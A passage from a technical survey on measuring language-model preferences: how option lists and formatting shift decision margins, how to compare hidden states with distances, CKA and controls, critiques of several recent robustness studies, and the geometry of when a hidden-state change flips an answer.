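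The largest shifts came from adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The correct label's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, because most of the paraphrase's probability came from the wrong answer it resembled. This moved the margin 0.37 nats towards the correct label. If the odds between the original two options had stayed fixed, the correct label's probability would have fallen to about 0.49.

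When the lists were padded with unrelated labels, the shift grew with the number of options, from 0.26 nats for four to 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. A margin from a four-option list is therefore not comparable with one from a 32-option list, even for the same pair of answers.

In the same study, adding between 1 and 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions to a call changed the average probability of the correct option by less than 0.0006. This was well inside the limit of ±0.02 that the team had set beforehand, so it is evidence that any effect is negligible. But the result applies to Jev's interface. An open-weight model that receives several questions in one prompt processes them as one text, and this result doesn't rule out interference there.

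The team's test of Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an open-weight model, is a more relevant comparison for experiments on hidden states. The model's prompt included all the options, and adding one option moved its margins by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, more than it moved Jev's.

The simplest remedy is to use the same option list in every condition and report it with the result. If the conclusion has to hold for other lists, asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removes the dependence on the list. In Jev, this reduced the shifts to below 0.02 nats, but the option with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 points less often than under the ordinary format. Separate questions give stable scores but lose any benefit the model got from comparing the options directly.

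### Meaningless formatting

Blank lines, extra spaces and equivalent punctuation don't change the question, so they should not change the margin. Testing this requires varying the prompt, because repeated samples from an unchanged prompt all come from the same distribution.

Mohammadi asked four models to choose between flight A, which costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B, which costs $350 and takes two. Adding five blank lines after the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing A from 0.915 to 0.593. The margin fell from 2.38 to 0.38 nats, but the model still chose A. In Muse Glimmer, adding four invisible characters raised the probability of A from 0.438 to 0.531. This flipped the answer from B to A, although the margin moved by only 0.37 nats, less than a fifth of the change in Gemma.

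Formatting changes also interact with one another. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's margin for A by 0.38 nats in the original prompt, but lowered it by 0.38 nats after nine other harmless edits. Changes meant to influence the answer can have equally unstable effects. Mohammadi tried to make the price look small by writing "costs only $200" in 1,024 equivalent wordings of the question. This raised the probability of the cheaper flight in 347 wordings, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248, so a researcher using only one wording could have reported any of these results.

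The remedy is to write several equivalent prompts before seeing any answers, measure the effect in each, and report the spread as well as the mean. Mohammadi also recommends including a change that should affect the answer, for comparison. Raising the price of flight A by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's margin by 3.25 nats in the original wording and by 2.50 after ten formatting and wording edits, so the price effect kept its sign but shrank by about a quarter. If a formatting change rescales the margin as well as adding a constant (an affine shift), its effect will depend on the starting margin, so the test prompts need to range from near-ties to confident answers.

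### Movement that probabilities hide

In Mohammadi's blank-line test, the margin moved most in Gemma 4 31B. It ranged over 5.19 nats, even though the model always answered B and gave flight A a probability below 0.001 whatever the number of blank lines.

The reason lies in the conversion from margin to probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$: a small change in the margin changes $p$ by only $p(1-p)$ times as much. The multiplier is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001 or 0.999. The same one-nat increase therefore looks very different depending on where it starts:

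| Margin before | Margin after | Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.9991 | 0.9997 | 0.0006 |

A range of 5.19 nats centred on a tie would take the probability from 0.07 to 0.93. If the probability stayed below 0.001, the same range would not show at three decimal places.

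The right scale depends on the question. The probability shows how often users will receive a different answer, and the movement in Gemma 4 31B is irrelevant for that purpose. Finding out whether an internal change affected the preference requires the margin, because the probability can stay near 0 or 1 while the preference weakens considerably.

Of the 13 models in MM-SystemOneBias, eight are decision models, built to return option probabilities as Jev does, and five are general-purpose models. When the probabilities shifted without changing the chosen answer, the size of the shift depended on the type of model.

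| Change to the prompt | Average shift, decision models (points) | Shifted by 10 points or more | Average shift, general models (points) | Shifted by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different option labels | 2.92 | 6.61% | 7.18 | 25.81% |
| Different option order | 5.09 | 15.60% | 8.19 | 28.87% |
| One irrelevant record added | 4.90 | 14.55% | 7.16 | 26.07% |
| Description that contradicts the image | 8.97 | 32.09% | 10.95 | 38.68% |
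| Someone else's wrong answer added | 8.88 | 31.63% | 15.84 | 50.75% |

Only the first three changes should leave the preference unchanged. A false description or someone else's opinion is new information, so some response from the model may be reasonable. Across all the changes tested, the average shifts ranged from 2.92 to 8.97 percentage points in the decision models and from 6.14 to 15.84 in the general ones. These shifts can't be converted into margins without the starting probabilities. A four-point fall reduces the margin by 0.16 nats if the probability starts at 0.55, but by 1.65 nats if it starts at 0.99. The margins of confident answers may therefore shift more than these averages suggest.

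### What passing the checks establishes

Every margin moves somewhat, so the limit on how much movement counts as a pass should be chosen before the measurements. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* uses a band of ±0.02 for a statistic computed from probabilities. It also calculates the range of values the statistic could take if the probability outside the listed answers belonged to either of them. The result passes if the whole range is inside the band, fails if the whole range is outside it, and is otherwise indeterminate. For a margin, the limit should be in nats, because Gemma 4 31B would pass a band of ±0.02 in probability even though its margin moves by 5.19 nats.

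A margin that passes every check is good evidence that the model favours one option's content over the other's, for that question, that list and the wordings tested. It is then reasonable to treat a change in the margin as a change in that preference if the change exceeds the noise floor and appears in both orders.

A preference that survives reordering the options may still not depend on the question. A model may recognise the right answer from the options alone, perhaps because the wrong ones sound implausible. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tests legal exam questions with the question text removed and points out that reordering the options does not solve this problem. Scoring the options without the question is an additional test that takes little compute. If the margin barely changes, the question contributes little to it.

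A reliable change in the margin also doesn't guarantee a visible change in behaviour. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small models on scores from a judge that favoured one animal, and measured the margin between two animals' names. They also scored all twelve animal names in the study, to rule out a shift affecting every animal. In four of the tests on Llama-3.2-1B, the margin showed a reliable shift in preference towards the judge's animal, but the share of sampled answers naming that animal changed by less than 0.002, which is too little to matter to anyone reading the answers.

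## How to measure a hidden-state change when the answer stays the same

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost certainly produce different last-token hidden states in a standard language model, even when they get the same answer. Their proof treats the distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a vanishingly small set of them. For any two different prompts, some choice of weights gives different states, so the distance can't be zero for all weights. Random initial weights have zero probability of falling in the small set, and training by gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

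Coarse rounding can break the proof's assumptions, but Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six models and never found two prompts with the same state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to output probabilities, so even a rewording that doesn't change the answer should shift some probabilities.

The distance a hidden state moves can be informative, but the fact that it moved is not a finding by itself. The distance depends on where and how the experimenter measures it, and it needs to be compared against controls.

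### Which layer and which token

Distances between hidden states have different scales in different layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between the prompts they tested grew with depth in GPT-2 Small. Layers also differ in how much they reflect wording. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fitted transformations that turn the states under one instruction into the states under another, then tested them on paraphrases of the second instruction. The transformations worked nearly as well for the paraphrases in all but the earliest layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct, but mainly in the deeper layers of LLaVA, which also takes images. A large distance in an early layer of LLaVA may therefore reflect mostly a change of wording.

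Reporting only the layer where the hidden states moved most overstates the change. If 30 layers all had the same true displacement, the largest of 30 noisy measurements would still be above it. To avoid this, researchers can choose the layer on one half of the items and measure displacement on the other half, or report every layer.

For a forced choice, the natural position at which to compare hidden states is the last prompt token, because the model computes its answer there. Both prompts should end with the same token, or the distance will include the difference between the tokens themselves. If a rewrite changes the prompt's length, position 20 in one version no longer corresponds to position 20 in the other, so earlier tokens have to be matched by their role in the sentence.

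Some experiments average the hidden states over the words of the model's reply. The distance between states then increases whenever the reply changes, which is a problem if the aim is to find internal changes that the answer doesn't show. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) has a similar problem. It reports that paraphrases that break a correct answer lie further from the original than those that preserve it, but it measures distance on the question and answer joined together, so a different answer increases the distance by itself.

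### Euclidean and cosine distance

For an original state $h$ and a changed state $h'$, the two usual measures of displacement are

$$d_{\text{Euclidean}} = \|h' - h\|, \qquad d_{\text{cosine}} = 1 - \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}.$$

Euclidean distance depends on both the length and the direction of the states, while cosine distance depends only on direction, so the two can rank changes in opposite orders. For example, moving $h = (3, 4)$ to $(6, 8)$ gives a Euclidean distance of 5 and a cosine distance of 0, while moving it to $(4, 3)$ gives 1.41 and 0.04. After the last layer, RMSNorm removes the length, so the first change has no effect on the margin and cosine distance is the better measure. In earlier layers length still matters, because adding the same vector to a longer state changes its direction less.

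*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses cosine distance on the grounds that direction is more sensitive to meaning. This measure is a reasonable default, but it can mislead in several ways.

Cosine distance isn't proportional to the angle between the states. For small angles, doubling the angle roughly quadruples the cosine distance, so small movements look even smaller next to large ones than they do with Euclidean distance.

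The range of cosine similarities expected by chance also depends on the number of dimensions. For random vectors in $d$ dimensions, cosine similarity averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. A similarity of 0.25 is common by chance in 16 dimensions, but one above 0.05 is rare in 4,096 dimensions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) makes this point and argues for comparing similarities with such a baseline.

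Real hidden states are far from random, and a few coordinates can dominate the result. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found this in every transformer it tested. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the expected cosine similarity between random tokens. Suppose two states both have the value 30 in one coordinate, while their remaining parts have length 10 and are perpendicular to each other. Their cosine similarity is

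$$\frac{30^2}{30^2 + 10^2} = 0.9,$$

although they have nothing in common apart from that coordinate. These dominant coordinates have averages far from zero, so subtracting each coordinate's mean over many prompts removes most of the effect. Without this step, a cosine distance of 0.01 in one model may represent a larger change than 0.1 in another.

### Similarity scores for whole datasets

Other scores compare two whole sets of states at once. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of $X$ be the state for one prompt, and let $Y$ hold the matching states from another condition or model. After subtracting the mean of each column, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) computes

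$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the prompts have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both sets. Rotating or uniformly rescaling all the states leaves it unchanged. This makes it suitable for comparing different models, whose coordinates don't correspond, and *Convergence Without Understanding* uses it to compare 14 of them.

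Within one model, the same property is a drawback. Adding a vector $c$ to every normalised final state $z$ leaves the CKA between the original and shifted states at exactly 1, because the calculation subtracts the mean. But it changes every margin between A and B by $c \cdot (u_A - u_B)$, which could flip every answer. Conversely, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) successfully trained language models to have a low CKA with one another, yet their predictions stayed very similar.

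Other researchers, cited in *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026), have found another limit of CKA. Directions with high variance can dominate the score even when directions with lower variance matter more for the task. In Raju's own tests, removing only the leading direction of variation lowered CKA to 0.27. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows why this happens. CKA adds the squares of the strengths $s_i$ of the shared directions, whereas the related Procrustes score adds the strengths themselves. If one direction has strength 10 and five others have strength 1, the strongest contributes 95% of the sum in CKA and 67% in Procrustes.

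CKA is also biased upwards with few prompts and many dimensions. With $n$ prompts in $d$ dimensions, the expected score for two unrelated sets of random vectors is roughly $d/(d+n)$, which is about 0.98 for 100 prompts and 4,096 dimensions. A debiased version corrects for this, and an uncorrected score should at least come with the score for shuffled prompts.

Scores that use only each prompt's nearest neighbours can lead to a different conclusion from global scores. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which larger models became more alike by neighbour overlap, but the trend largely vanished with global scores. Reporting both kinds can help. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* used average cosine distance and a neighbour measure to show that fine-tuning had rearranged states relative to one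 another rather than only shifting them all together. A score for a whole dataset can't show which prompts' states moved, so a study of individual answers needs a distance for each prompt.

### Controls

Suppose a changed prompt moves the state by a cosine distance of 0.05. Three other distances, measured at the same layer and position, help to interpret it:

| Comparison with the original prompt | Illustrative distance | Use |
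|---|---|---|
| Small change of surface wording | 0.02 | Estimates the effect of changing a few words |
| Rewrite with the same meaning | 0.03 | Estimates the effect of rephrasing |
| Unrelated input | 0.25 | Gives the distance between inputs with nothing in common |

The change moved the hidden state 0.02 further than a rewrite did, and a fifth as far as an unrelated input did. The rewrite's distance should be subtracted from the change's distance within each item before averaging, because some prompts are more sensitive than others to any change. Several rewrites per item are better than one, because a single rewrite may move the state unusually little or unusually far.

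The distance to unrelated inputs depends on how they are chosen. The hidden states for two pictures of kitchens will usually be closer together than those for a kitchen and a football match, so the same movement looks larger when the control comes from the same category. Some changes can also move a state further than the distance to an unrelated input.

A control should also match the test prompt in how clear the answer is, because the hidden state just before the answer contains the information that determines the margin between the chosen answer and the alternatives. If the test prompt has an obvious answer and the control does not, part of the distance between their hidden states reflects that difference in margin.

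When an experiment changes the weights or the hidden state, the prompt stays the same, so rewrites of it are less relevant. The baseline is then the distance between repeat runs, together with the distance produced by a change of similar size that should have no particular effect.

### Altered pictures and the same answer

Wani and colleagues focused on cases where the hidden state changes but the answer stays the same. They gave Qwen3-VL-2B multiple-choice questions from SEEDBench, in four runs of 3,500 images each. They also showed the model about 24 altered versions of each image, which were shifted sideways by up to 16 pixels, padded or cropped, shrunk, rotated by 30 degrees, or overlaid with text such as "Answer is B". The overlaid text always named an option the model had not chosen.

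At least one alteration flipped the answer for 37.6% of the images, partly because each image was altered many times. A single alteration flipped the answer 7.9% of the time. Misleading text flipped 19.2% of answers, compared with 6.4% for random characters in the same box and 4.3% for an empty box, so most of the effect came from the text's meaning. But when the model had answered correctly, only 10.7% of the misleading overlays changed its answer to a wrong one.

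To measure displacement, they compared each altered image with its original, then compared the original with other images chosen at random. The cosine distance between unrelated images averaged 0.228. The paper gives displacement as a percentage of that value, and its Euclidean distances allow the same calculation:

| Alteration | Answers flipped | Displacement, % of unrelated images (cosine) | Displacement, % of unrelated images (Euclidean) |
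|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| Shrinking | 7.9% | 4.8% | 13.3% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 8.8% | 24.1% |
| Misleading text | 19.2% | 77.7% | 82.8% |

Wani and colleagues conclude that misleading text can move a model's hidden state towards the region of unrelated images while the answer stays the same. The 77.7% figure may not support this conclusion, for several reasons.

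The paper describes the averages as covering all the altered images, apparently including those where the answer changed. Nearly a fifth of the overlays changed the answer, and these cases may account for much of the hidden-state movement. If their average distance were 0.5, for instance, the unchanged cases would average about 0.10, or 44% of the distance between unrelated images.

The figure also comes from a measurement that includes generated text. For this measurement, the prompt listed the options but asked the model to answer in its own words, and the researchers averaged the states over the reply. An overlay that changes the reply changes this average, even if the option with the highest score is the same. They acknowledge that the measurement carries this extra variation and say that they base their conclusions on others. The choice matters a great deal, as the cosine distances for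 all five measurements show:

| States compared | Shift | Rotation | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last context token, options not listed | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.134 |
| Last context token, options listed | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Average over reply, options not listed | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.078 |
| Average over reply, one listed option | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Average over reply, options listed but own words | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.180 |

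For misleading text, the value in the last row is almost five times the value in the row above. The two context-token measurements are taken before the model replies, so the wording of the reply can't affect them. They also show that misleading text moves the state further than rotation does, which makes that ordering well supported for this model. The closeness to unrelated images is not well supported, because the paper makes that comparison for Qwen3-VL-2B only with the own-words measurement.

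The average of 77.7% has a standard deviation of 88.6 percentage points. Distances can't be negative, so a spread this wide means the distribution is strongly skewed. Many images must have moved much less than the average, and some moved further than the typical distance between unrelated images. A mixture of unchanged and completely different replies would produce this pattern, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

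The result also depends on the model. In Gemma-3-4B, misleading text moved the hidden states by 0.042 on the same measure, which is 18% of the 0.229 for unrelated images. Rotation moved them slightly further than the text did. In Gemma-3-12B, the shift from misleading text was 21% of the shift from unrelated images.

Across these alterations, the great majority of answers stayed the same while the hidden states moved, slightly for shifts and more for text. These results do not show that states can move as far apart as those of unrelated images without the answer changing. Showing that would require measuring the movement at the last prompt token, only for unchanged answers, and comparing it with the distance between the states of unrelated images at the same token.

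### Contradictory captions and correct choices

Zhao and colleagues avoid two of these problems in their caption test, S³E, by measuring the hidden state before the model answers and keeping only the cases where it chooses the correct caption. They pair the correct caption with a second one, which may contradict the image in one respect, such as an object, an attribute or a relation. The second caption may instead be a lexical control, which changes the wording but not the meaning, or a random caption from another item.

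The 11,522 contradictory captions come from three public test sets and cover 7,838 images. Five annotators checked each of 120 items, and 95.0% of the contradictory captions in this sample were valid. Requiring the model to reject the contradictory caption in both orders left 79 to 85% of the items, depending on the model.

For each second caption, the researchers computed the cosine distance from a reference state for the same image and order, taken with a caption that fits the image. They averaged over the two orders and subtracted the lexical control's distance from that of the contradictory caption:

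$$\Delta_{\text{lexical}} = d_{\text{contradictory}} - d_{\text{lexical}}.$$

The effect size in the table is the average of this excess divided by its standard deviation across items.

| Model | Lexical control | Contradictory caption | Excess | Effect size | Contradictory minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.0063 | 0.0254 | 0.0190 | 2.12 | −0.0156 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.0651 | 0.1332 | 0.0681 | 4.28 | −0.0147 |
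| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1362 | 0.2655 | 0.1293 | 2.85 | +0.0295 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.0003 | 0.0096 | 0.0093 | 5.45 | −0.0016 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.0032 | 0.0413 | 0.0381 | 2.01 | −0.0399 |

The excess was consistently positive, in at least 99.9% of items for every model, but its size is harder to interpret. Gemma3-4B has the smallest excess but the largest effect size because its excess varies so little between items, so neither column can be used to rank the models by sensitivity.

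The researchers also chose the layer after seeing the data, picking the one where contradictory captions produced the strongest signal. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the distance at that layer was 0.2655, but a similar distance measure averaged over the upper half of the layers was 0.0767. The average shows that the movement isn't confined to one layer. But the researchers didn't subtract the lexical control from it, so no estimate of the excess is independent of the choice of layer.

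Random captions moved the state further than contradictory ones in four of the five models, as one would expect if states simply move more when captions differ more. In the fifth, Qwen3-VL-8B, the contradictory caption moved the state further in 85.3% of items. The comparison therefore doesn't support a general claim that contradictions have a special effect.

A more basic problem with the lexical control is that both captions fit the image, so the model has two correct answers and little reason to prefer either, whereas a trial with a contradictory caption has only one. The excess over the lexical control could therefore reflect the difference between a clear decision and a near-tie. Random captions also leave only one correct answer, so they avoid this problem, and the excess over them is mostly negative.

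To test the role of the margin, Zhao and colleagues fitted a regression that adjusts for the margin and for word overlap between captions. They also repeated the comparison on the half of the items whose margins differed least between the contradictory and control trials.

| Model | Original excess | After regression | Half with closest margins | Largest margin difference in that half (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
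| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.0190 | 0.0131 | 0.0137 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.0681 | 0.0597 | 0.0627 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1293 | 0.1409 | 0.1405 | 3.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.0093 | 0.0090 | 0.0089 | 6.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.0381 | 0.0105 | 0.0247 | 5.0 |

The excess stayed positive in every model, which suggests that the margin doesn't explain all of it. But in InternVL3-2B the regression removed 72% of it. The matching is also loose, since a difference of 2.3 nats changes the odds by a factor of 10, and a difference of 8.8 nats by a factor of more than 6,000. A regression can only remove the linear part of the margin's effect. A stricter test would compare contradictory captions with controls that have one correct answer and a margin within, say, 0.2 nats of theirs.

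### Larger shifts without better code

In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that larger hidden-state movements don't go with larger changes in performance, as they should if larger movements were more important. The model's task is to write a program, so there is no margin between fixed options to measure, but they can count how many programs pass. They compared the hidden states at the last prompt token with and without example tests in the prompt, using cosine distance averaged over layers.

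On MBPP+, a set of Python exercises, adding one, two and three tests to the prompt moved the hidden state by average distances of 0.0234, 0.0262 and 0.0289. The pass rates were 65.9%, 68.3% and 68.3%, so the third test moved the state further without raising the pass rate. The largest distance, 0.0428, came from prompts that had the tests but no description of the task, and these produced fewer correct programs.

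On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, a larger change in Qwen3.6-27B's hidden states also did not mean more problems solved. Tests from the right problem moved the states by 0.0185, and the model solved 74 of 175 problems, compared with 69 without tests. Tests copied from a different problem moved the states about twice as far, by 0.0386, and the model solved 68.

Liang and colleagues label these measurements historical and exploratory. The differences in solved problems are within noise, since two runs with identical prompts and no tests solved 69 and 73 problems. The irrelevant tests also came with the wrong function interface, which could hurt performance by itself. The study gives clear cases where a larger displacement brought no benefit, so displacement can't be used to measure how much a change helped, though the study doesn't show that displacement and performance are unrelated.

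### Fragility or ordinary encoding

When the hidden states move but the answer stays the same, Wani and colleagues interpret the movement as hidden instability. On this view, the answer stayed the same by luck, and a further disturbance may change it. Their strongest evidence is that the alterations that moved the states most also changed the most answers. They also added increasing noise to pictures and found that the margin fell steadily before the answer changed.

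The other interpretation is that the hidden states move because the model is encoding a different input. A picture with "Answer is B" written on it contains words that the original doesn't, and a model that can read should represent them. In that case, the movement is not a problem in itself, though a changed answer would be. Zhao and colleagues allow for this interpretation, writing that a larger displacement can reflect better differentiation between captions as well as fragility.

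When the hidden state changes but the answer doesn't, the better default explanation seems to be that the model is simply encoding a different prompt, rather than that its answer is fragile. This follows from the proof that different prompts have different states, and it explains why random captions usually move states further than contradictory ones. It also fits the Qwen3-VL results. The excess displacement was almost seven times as large in the 8B model as in the 2B model, yet each model rejected the contradictory caption in both orders for 84% of items. Cosine distances from two models aren't strictly comparable, but if displacement meant fragility, those choices would probably show some sign of it.

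The evidence for fragility is inconclusive because it compares types of alteration, not individual items. Misleading text moves states more than rotation does and flips more answers, but this doesn't show that, among pictures with the same text, those whose states moved further were closer to flipping. The falling margins are better evidence of fragility, but they don't measure how far the states moved. If the margin already shows that an answer is weak, measuring the displacement as well may add no information.

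A two-stage experiment could test whether hidden-state movement indicates a fragile answer or ordinary encoding. The first stage would apply one alteration, keep the items whose answers stayed the same, and record how far each item's hidden state moved. The second would apply an unrelated alteration to those items and count how many answers flip, comparing items that had equal margins before any alteration. Equal margins are essential because answers with small margins flip more easily, regardless of how far their states moved. If movement indicates fragility, the items that moved further in the first stage should flip more often in the second. If they flip equally often, the movement was probably ordinary encoding.

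Neither Wani and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues ran this experiment. A result in favour of fragility would still only show a correlation. To test whether the hidden-state change itself weakens the answer, researchers would have to put the original state back into the altered run and measure how much of the margin is restored.

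## Why some hidden-state changes flip the answer and larger ones do not

A hidden-state change flips a choice between two answers only if it moves the decision margin past zero. How far the margin moves depends on the change's direction as well as its size. For a change before the last layer, it also depends on what the remaining layers do to the change, so the last layer is the simplest place to start.

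### Direction at the last layer

If we ignore the final normalisation for now, the margin is the dot product of the last hidden state $h$ and the readout direction $g = u_A - u_B$. With $g = (0.5, 0, 0)$ and $h = (2, 1, 1)$, the margin is 1.0.

| Change | Size | New state | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (2, 1, 1) | 1.0 |
| (0, 6, 0) | 6 | (2, 7, 1) | 1.0 |
| (−2.5, 0, 0) | 2.5 | (−0.5, 1, 1) | −0.25 |

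The change of size 6 is perpendicular to $g$ and has no effect, while the much smaller one flips the answer. In general, a change $\delta$ moves the margin by

$$g \cdot \delta = \|g\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the readout direction. The most efficient way to lower the margin is to move directly against $g$, where the cosine is −1. The shortest change that reaches a tie therefore has length $m/\|g\|$, which is 1.0/0.5 = 2 here. Going any further in that direction flips the answer, and no change shorter than 2 can do so.

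In a real model, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to $g$. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between $g$ and a random direction is typically about 1/64, so a random change typically needs a length of about 128 to have the same effect as a change of length 2 along $g$. The answer can therefore stay the same when a lot of random noise is added to the hidden state, yet flip after a small change in the right direction.

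With more than two options, each alternative to the current answer has its own readout direction, and the highest-scoring alternative isn't always the one that needs the smallest hidden-state change. Suppose the current answer is A, B trails it by 1.0 with a readout direction of length 0.5, and C trails it by 1.2 with one of length 0.8. The hidden state has to move a distance of at least 2 for B to tie with A, but only 1.5 for C to do so.

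### The effect of normalisation

With RMSNorm, the margin becomes

$$m = \frac{g \cdot h}{r(h)},$$

where $r(h)$ is the state's root-mean-square size and $g$ now includes the learned weights. For $(2, 1, 1)$, $r$ is 1.41 and the margin is 0.71. The change of size 6 raises $r$ to 4.24, which lowers the margin to 0.24. It can't change the sign, because $r$ is always positive and $g \cdot h$ is still 1.0. The smaller change gives a margin of −0.29.

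The change of size 6 removed two thirds of the margin, but the shortest change that flips the answer still has length 2, because a tie still requires $g \cdot h = 0$. After normalisation, the margin depends only on the angle between the state and $g$. Lengthening the part of the state perpendicular to $g$ brings this angle closer to 90°, which shrinks the margin but leaves the state's distance from a tie unchanged. Two states with different margins can therefore be equally far from a flip.

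Normalisation also changes the direction in which a small step moves the margin fastest. Making $h$ longer no longer has any effect, so this direction is $g$ without its component along $h$:

$$\nabla_h m = \frac{1}{r(h)}\left(g - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h\right).$$

The gradient of the margin at $(2, 1, 1)$ is (0.118, −0.118, −0.118). Extrapolating from it gives a margin of 0 after the change of size 6 and 0.41 after the smaller one. The true margins are 0.24 and −0.29, so the estimate fails to predict that the smaller change flips the answer. The estimate is reliable only for changes that are small compared with the state.

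Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested the direction and length of hidden states separately in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their 144 prompts asked which month comes a given number of months after another. They replaced the direction of the last token's state with the average direction of states that lead to a different month, and kept its length the same. In roughly the last third of the layers, this moved the model's preference towards that month. Changing only the length did not have this effect at any layer.

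Haim and McNamee explain that a hidden state's length acts at the readout like an inverse temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities without reordering the options. The final normalisation, which their formula leaves out, removes even that effect. The result for length is weaker evidence about earlier layers, because they rescaled each state to the average length for the target month, which is a tiny change if the months have similar averages.

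### Earlier layers

At an earlier layer, the readout direction is the gradient of the margin with respect to that layer's state. The chain rule gives it as

$$g_\ell = J_\ell^\top g_{\text{last}},$$

where the matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the last state responds to small changes at layer $\ell$. This matrix depends on the prompt, so the same change can raise the margin on one question and lower it on another. The remaining layers may shrink a change, enlarge it or turn it in a new direction.

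Hu and colleagues tried to predict errors from this gradient halfway through Qwen3-32B. For each wrong option, they divided the estimated drop in the margin by the clean margin, so a ratio above 1 predicts a flip. On new questions with an unfamiliar type of rewrite, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the clean margin alone. The ratio almost never exceeded 1, although 193 of the rewrites had caused errors. Hu and colleagues reject this approximation but don't conclude that gradients are always uninformative.

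The straight-line estimate probably fails partly because a rewrite moves the last token's state too far. A rewrite also changes the states at other positions, and later attention layers bring those differences into the last position. Two rewrites could therefore give the same last-token state halfway through the model and still produce different margins.

### Splitting a change into two parts

It is possible to describe exactly how a stretch of layers transforms a change, using a decomposition that Hu and colleagues introduced. Let $\delta_a$ be the difference between the two runs' last-token states where the stretch starts, and $\delta_b$ the difference where it ends. Then $u = \delta_b - \delta_a$ is the difference between what the layers added in the two runs. It has a part along $\delta_a$ and a part $r$ perpendicular to it:

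$$q = \frac{\delta_a \cdot u}{\|\delta_a\|^2}, \qquad r = u - q\,\delta_a, \qquad \delta_b = (1+q)\,\delta_a + r.$$

If $\rho = \|r\|/\|\delta_a\|$ is the relative size of the perpendicular part, Pythagoras' theorem gives the local gain:

$$\left(\frac{\|\delta_b\|}{\|\delta_a\|}\right)^2 = (1+q)^2 + \rho^2.$$

When $q$ is negative, the layers add a change in the opposite direction to the incoming one, and at $q = -1$ the two cancel. The total displacement can still grow, because the layers may also add a perpendicular change. For example, the gain is 1.3 when $q = -0.5$ and $\rho = 1.2$.

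Suppose the incoming change is $(2, 0)$, the readout direction at the end of the stretch is $(0, 0.4)$ and the clean margin is 0.5. If the readout is linear, three possible outcomes are:

| Change at the end | $q$ | $\rho$ | Gain | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| (1, −1.5) | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.1 |
| (6, 0) | 2 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.5 |

The first two changes have the same size and gain, but one strengthens the answer and the other flips it. The last change is more than three times as large but has no effect.

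Hu and colleagues state the general result as a proposition. For a fixed non-zero incoming change $\delta_a$, a fixed $q$ and a fixed positive $\rho$, all the resulting changes have the same size and gain, whichever way the perpendicular part points. But a linear readout can give them different values if its direction $g$ has a component perpendicular to $\delta_a$.

The proof takes two steps. Write the perpendicular part as $\rho\|\delta_a\|\hat r$, where $\hat r$ has length 1. The formula for the gain doesn't contain $\hat r$, so turning it leaves the size of the change the same. The change in margin, however, is

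$$g \cdot \delta_b = (1+q)\,g \cdot \delta_a + \rho\,\|\delta_a\|\,g \cdot \hat r.$$

Let $g_\perp$ be the component of $g$ perpendicular to $\delta_a$. The last term is $+\rho\|\delta_a\|\|g_\perp\|$ when $\hat r$ points along $g_\perp$, and reversing $\hat r$ reverses its sign. The two directions therefore give different margins even though $q$, $\rho$, the size and the gain are the same.

This difference can decide the answer when $\rho\|\delta_a\|\|g_\perp\|$ exceeds the margin that remains after counting the part along $\delta_a$. In the example, this product is 0.6 and the margin is 0.5. With a clean margin of 0.7, neither direction would flip the answer. The proposition implies that size and gain can't determine the answer in general. Whether direction matters in a particular model has to be tested, and Hu and colleagues did this by swapping the perpendicular parts of different changes.

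### Self-repair

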